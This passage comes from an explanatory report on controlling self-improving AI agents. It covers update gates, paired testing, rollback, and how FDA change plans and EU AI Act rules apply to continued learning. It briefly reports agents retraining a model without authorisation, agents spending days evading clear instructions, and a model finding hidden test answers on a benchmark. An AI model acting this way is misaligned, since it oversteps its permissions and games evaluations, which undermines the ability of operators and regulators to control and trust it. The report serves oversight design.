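Weight changes are also harder to confine than notes. A note affects an agent only when the agent reads it, and an operator can keep other agents from reading it. Changed weights can affect every answer the model gives. Willison reports that the edit GPT-6 Astra made to improve the small model's mathematics also tripled its score on a test of following instructions. In another experiment by Fan and colleagues, a repair that a model found using text problems also restored its ability to answer questions about images. Those effects were welcome, but harmful ones can spread in the same way.

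Operators can limit the spread by giving each service its own copy of the model. They could instead use an adapter, a small set of additional weights that one application loads on top of an unchanged model, which takes less memory than a full copy. With an adapter for kelp, the translator could learn the language while the coding agent and the hospital's other services kept the original model. The translator could still memorise private data or stop refusing requests that the original model refuses.

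### Separate permission to train and to deploy

Training and deployment may each be a normal part of an engineer's job, but Irregular warns that together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. An update gate for weights should therefore require a separate permission for each. The agent could train a copy in a separate workspace, but only a person, or a release system the agent cannot alter, could replace the model in use. If Irregular had separated these permissions, the agent could have fine-tuned the model and submitted it for approval, but the kelp application and later coding agents would have kept using the old weights until the new ones were approved.

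Permission to train needs its own limits. Training on pharmacy records is a privacy problem even if nobody deploys the new model, because the model may still contain the records. The hospital should approve the data before training and record which examples went into each version.

Some developers put such limits in the agent's instructions. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tells its agent to make one focused change, touch as few components as possible, and leave tests and evaluation code alone. An explicit limit might well have been enough for Irregular's agent, which had broken no rule. But OpenAI's agents in July spent days trying to get around clear instructions, so an operator should also block the action technically, for example by denying the agent permission to write to the live model's files so that it cannot replace them through a misunderstanding.

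A hospital may also need legal approval for some changes, as the next section explains.

### Testing beyond the task

The kelp application needed its kelp translations tested, and the agent had tools for that. The gate has to test everything else the model does. For a shared model, that includes the refusals each service relies on, the coding agent's work, and whether the model can reproduce parts of its training data.

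The 9-billion-parameter model's failure shows why the test must include questions the old version answered correctly. Fan and colleagues use a paired test, in which both versions answer the same problems and the software counts changes in each direction. In one test of the edit to the 27-billion-parameter model, 14 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The net gain of ten is a sensible measure for practice problems. In a pharmacy, someone should also read the four new errors, because a single fatal recommendation would outweigh ten better answers about headache tablets.

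Detecting rare failures requires large tests. Suppose the updated model wrongly answers 1% of the requests it should refuse. The chance that 100 independent test requests reveal no failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 requests, it falls to about 5%. The hospital would need a test of that size for each kind of refusal it cares about, and even then could still miss failures rarer than 1%.

The agent must not be able to find the test answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* found that Hyperagents' programming tests could expose hidden answers through the code's stored history. Hyperagents' developers confirmed the problem and the proposed fix of deleting that history from the agent's workspace.

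It also matters who runs the tests. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a computer can run. If a compiler compiles its own later versions, malicious code hidden in it can copy itself into each of them, even if the source code looks clean. Similarly, if the retrained model also powers the agent that reviews the next update, the agent may miss a lost refusal because it has lost the same refusal. The gate should use a reviewer that the update cannot change, such as an older, fixed model or a person.

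Like the stored skills in the last section, weight updates that are harmless alone may conflict, so each new version also needs testing as a whole. Wen identifies independent validation and interactions between updates as two of the main constraints on self-improvement.

### A way back

Rolling the model back to an earlier version is simple if the operator has kept a clean copy of the old weights where the agent cannot overwrite it. Restoring that copy undoes the whole weight change, including effects that nobody has noticed or understood.

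This is usually better than trying to repair the model. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by filling eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and repaired the copy without reading the original weights, but accuracy recovered only to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also changed 19 matrices that didn't need repair. Its change to the faulty matrix alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so an agent's tests can lead it to choose a repair that does needless damage.

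Restoring the weights does not undo what the model did in the meantime, such as showing a patient record to a stranger. The retrained coding agent may have written software, and the pharmacy agent may have stored notes based on bad advice. The agents that built new skills on flawed ones regained little after researchers removed the flawed skills, and a rollback of weights could leave similar damage behind. The hospital should therefore label every note, code change and recommendation with the version of the model that produced it, so staff know what to recheck.

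The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. One way is to release a new version to a single service first, keep the old version running beside it, and compare their answers before releasing the new one to other services. This would barely delay the kelp application, since the translator was useless before the update and could receive the new model as soon as it passed its tests. The coding agent didn't need kelp and could have stayed on the old version.

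## Rules that fix in advance what a system may learn: medical devices and EU law

The hospital can decide how to check changes to most of its software. If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer also needs a regulator's permission to sell it. The regulator bases that permission on tests of one version. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats this as a question of identity, because a system that has changed enough is legally a new one and needs a new certificate.

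The simplest solution is to lock the device so that it stops learning once it is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and most such devices stay locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI. But a locked device can become less accurate as patients, equipment and treatments change, and manufacturers don't have to report a gradual decline to the FDA's database of harmful events. US and EU law therefore also let manufacturers set out in advance how a system will change.

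### The predetermined change control plan

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer skip the new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised along with the device.

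The FDA explained how to write such a plan in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The 2024 text illustrates them with an imaginary intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

- **Description of modifications.** This lists each planned change, here retraining on more data to reduce false alarms. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software or a person will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same one.
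- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The pass mark is fixed beforehand. The monitor's false alarms must fall significantly, while its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, may not drop by more than a stated margin.
- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

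An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded", so selling it would be illegal and the FDA could seek to seize it.

### Data and testing

The FDA distinguishes training data, tuning data (used to choose between trained models) and test data. Developers must keep the test data away from the model during training. The test data should generally come from different hospitals and represent the patients who will use the device.

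The FDA also asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data repeatedly. Suppose a useless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tries 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. An agent that proposes hundreds of updates to itself would have this problem far more often than a company that retrains once a year.

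Each new version should be compared with both the previous version and the original. If each update may lower the monitor's sensitivity by two percentage points and the manufacturer compares each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower it by ten points. Comparing each version with the original limits the total loss to two points. The same precaution would help with the slow decline in safety that Shao and colleagues saw in models training on their own tasks.

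If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define limits on how much those updates may change the software.

### What falls outside a plan

A plan covers only the changes it lists, so an unlisted improvement is not covered. In another version of the monitor example, the retrained model turns out to be able to predict that a patient will become unstable. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In a different example, a program that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes learns to spot collapsed lungs just as accurately, which its plan also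 doesn't cover.

The plan covers the method for making a change as well as the change itself. If a manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to use a different standard for what counts as a correct answer, it needs a new application, even though the change was on the list.

Changes must also keep the device within its intended use. Under the August 2025 guidance, as summarised in *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

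### An authorised device: Fibresolve

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it together with a change control plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under that plan.

The update had to meet the same thresholds as the original device for overall sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the device correctly clears. The developers used separate groups of patients to retrain, tune and test the model, because training on other records of the test patients might have inflated its results.

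The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients. An overall score can hide such a loss. If accuracy rises by 2 points for 90% of patients and falls by 10 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

Fibresolve is locked between updates, so it learns only when its developers retrain it. They decided what it should learn, from which data, and what result would be good enough, so the plan worked without anyone having to predict what the device might select to learn on its own.

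### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

Before selling a high-risk system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The system needs a new assessment if someone later makes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

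Article 43(4) applies this to systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining for which the provider has already defined the permitted updates and the expected changes in performance.

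Article 15(4) also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Suppose the pharmacy agent learns from how often pharmacists accept its recommendations. It recommends a combination that is safe in only 60% of cases, but busy pharmacists accept 95% of its recommendations without checking. The agent would learn to treat its recommendations as nearly always right, although the acceptances contain no new evidence about the drugs' safety. The provider could prevent this by training the agent only on cases in which someone checked the outcome.

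EU legislators postponed these duties in 2026, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 15. It does not cover Article 43, which is in section 5, but that article has little practical effect until the requirements it refers to apply.

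*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that an organisation using a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies the system. An agent that retrained its model without asking, as the one in Irregular's experiment did, might therefore give the hospital those obligations before anyone there knew about the change.

### An agent that chooses its own questions

A plan suits Fibresolve because it has one function. It is much harder to write one for an agent that decides what to learn.

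| What the plan has to fix | Fibresolve | A self-directed pharmacy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Patient records chosen by the developers | Whatever seems relevant to the current question |
| Measure of success | Sensitivity and specificity for one disease | Different for each question |
| When to stop | When the update passes or fails its test | When the agent thinks it knows enough |
| Test cases | A reserved set of patients | Cases for questions nobody has asked yet |

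A manufacturer could supply most of the missing facts it foresees before selling an agent. The gaps that remain are largely the ones nobody foresaw, so the more useful it would be for the agent to learn something by itself, the less likely a plan is to mention it.

The impact assessment would also become unmanageable. A plan with three optional updates allows eight combinations, which a manufacturer can consider one by one. An agent that writes 20 notes could be running with any of more than a million combinations. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific modifications.

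However, the manufacturer can predict some kinds of gaps. It knows that new drug labels will appear, though not what they will say. Its plan could let the agent add drug interactions from official labels to its memory in a fixed format. Each addition would have to pass an update gate that compared the updated agent with the original version. A claim from a forum about a herbal remedy would fall outside the plan, so the agent would have to refer the question to the pharmacist. Such a plan would take away most of the agent's freedom to choose what to learn.

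*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) takes a broader approach with a self-evolving agent for credit decisions, designed around Article 43(4). The model's weights stay fixed. The agent can change only its harness (the software and instructions around the model), and each change has to pass a gate. In effect, the provider would describe the gate in advance without specifying what the agent will learn.

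It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this. "Any change that passes our gate" barely describes what the system will become, and the FDA would probably consider it too vague. EU law leaves more room for argument because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, the Act does not specify in how much detail predetermined changes must be described. The credit agent also has no mechanism for monitoring bias, which matters a great deal in lending. Its designers could not test for bias because their benchmark contained no protected characteristics.

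A US bank using the same agent would have no comparable rule to follow. The guidance that US banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, though the agencies have announced that they will request information about it.

### Whether the rules reach memory and tools

Both regimes can apply to changes outside the weights. The US test is whether a change anywhere in the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The EU definition refers to a change to an "AI system", which is broader than the model. A stored note that stops the pharmacy agent from calling the pharmacist could meet either test.

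These rules are hard to apply. The FDA wrote many of its recommendations with retraining in mind, but an agent's memory can change hundreds of times between two training runs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also describes a possible loophole in the EU rules. An organisation could change a model's behaviour through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that the change was not substantial, even if the effect was the same. It could make the same argument about changes to memory. The argument is weak because the definition of a substantial change depends on its effect, but a regulator would have to notice the change before objecting.

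*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers gradual drift in behaviour the hardest case. Suppose the pharmacy agent writes 2,000 notes in three months. No single note makes much difference, but together they halve the number of times it consults the pharmacist. Nobody could say which note was the substantial modification. The paper therefore argues that developers should treat an agent's changing state as part of the system's design and keep versions of it. Without a defined boundary around that state, it says, substantial modification is impossible to measure.

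Neither regime requires a new approval each time an agent reads something. *AI Agents Under EU Law* takes the view that adaptive behaviour is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated it. If the provider assessed the pharmacy agent as a system that searches the web, the agent can do so every day without a new approval. A false page could then mislead it into harming a patient, even though the agent has not changed in the legal sense.

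The rules also depend on what a system is for. An application that translates requests into kelp is not a medical device, and EU law would treat it as high-risk only if someone used it for one of the purposes the law covers. But if a medical device ran on the same weights, retraining the model for kelp would also modify the device, probably in a way that no plan had described.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

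In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to seek comments on how it should regulate such devices. The paper changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

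The discussion paper compares testing a device that accepts open-ended questions to assessing a doctor, since neither can be tested on every case they might meet. The FDA would instead test a range of abilities in the complete device, including any memory and tools, as patients or clinicians will use it. For agents, the tests would cover recognising errors made by tools and stopping for a person before irreversible actions. The manufacturer could repeat the tests after a change. The FDA also asks how to handle changes made by the underlying model's supplier, who may update the model without consulting the device's manufacturer.

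This suits a self-directed agent better than a list of planned lessons would, because the tests can stay the same whatever the agent learns. The tests still need cases the agent has not seen and cannot look up.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument is good when people can correct the errors, but weaker when the errors are fatal, because monitoring finds them only after they have happened. Monitoring can also be slow. If clinicians review a random 1% of the agent's answers, then on average 100 harmful errors occur for every one they see.

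### Too loose or too rigid

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the EU rules are too loose for agents. The Act relies largely on information that providers report before sale, but many of the risks become apparent only in use and change as agents learn. Providers must update their documents but can generally do so in periodic reports, which may omit important information. For example, an agent that rewrites its memory every hour could become unsafe and do harm between two accurate reports. The paper argues that stricter wording would probably not solve this, because regulators also need the staff, money and technical means to monitor agents.

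Manufacturers have the opposite complaint. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead companies in the EU to sell devices that do not learn. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to EU medical device law. According to the paper, this would likely help only to some extent, since developers of innovative systems often cannot anticipate their changes when they apply. The FDA's discussion paper drew similarly divided responses. *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 comments with competing advice.

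Both criticisms can be right, because the rules strictly control changes a manufacturer proposes openly but only loosely control those that happen unannounced after sale. That gives manufacturers a reason to let an agent adapt through its memory, where a regulator is less likely to notice, instead of retraining it, which needs a plan or a new application. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring a dated record of every lasting change, including notes and tools, and by repeating the original safety tests on the agent as it currently runs. The hospital's pharmacist could then see that the agent had stopped calling her, and when, even if no plan covered the note that caused it.
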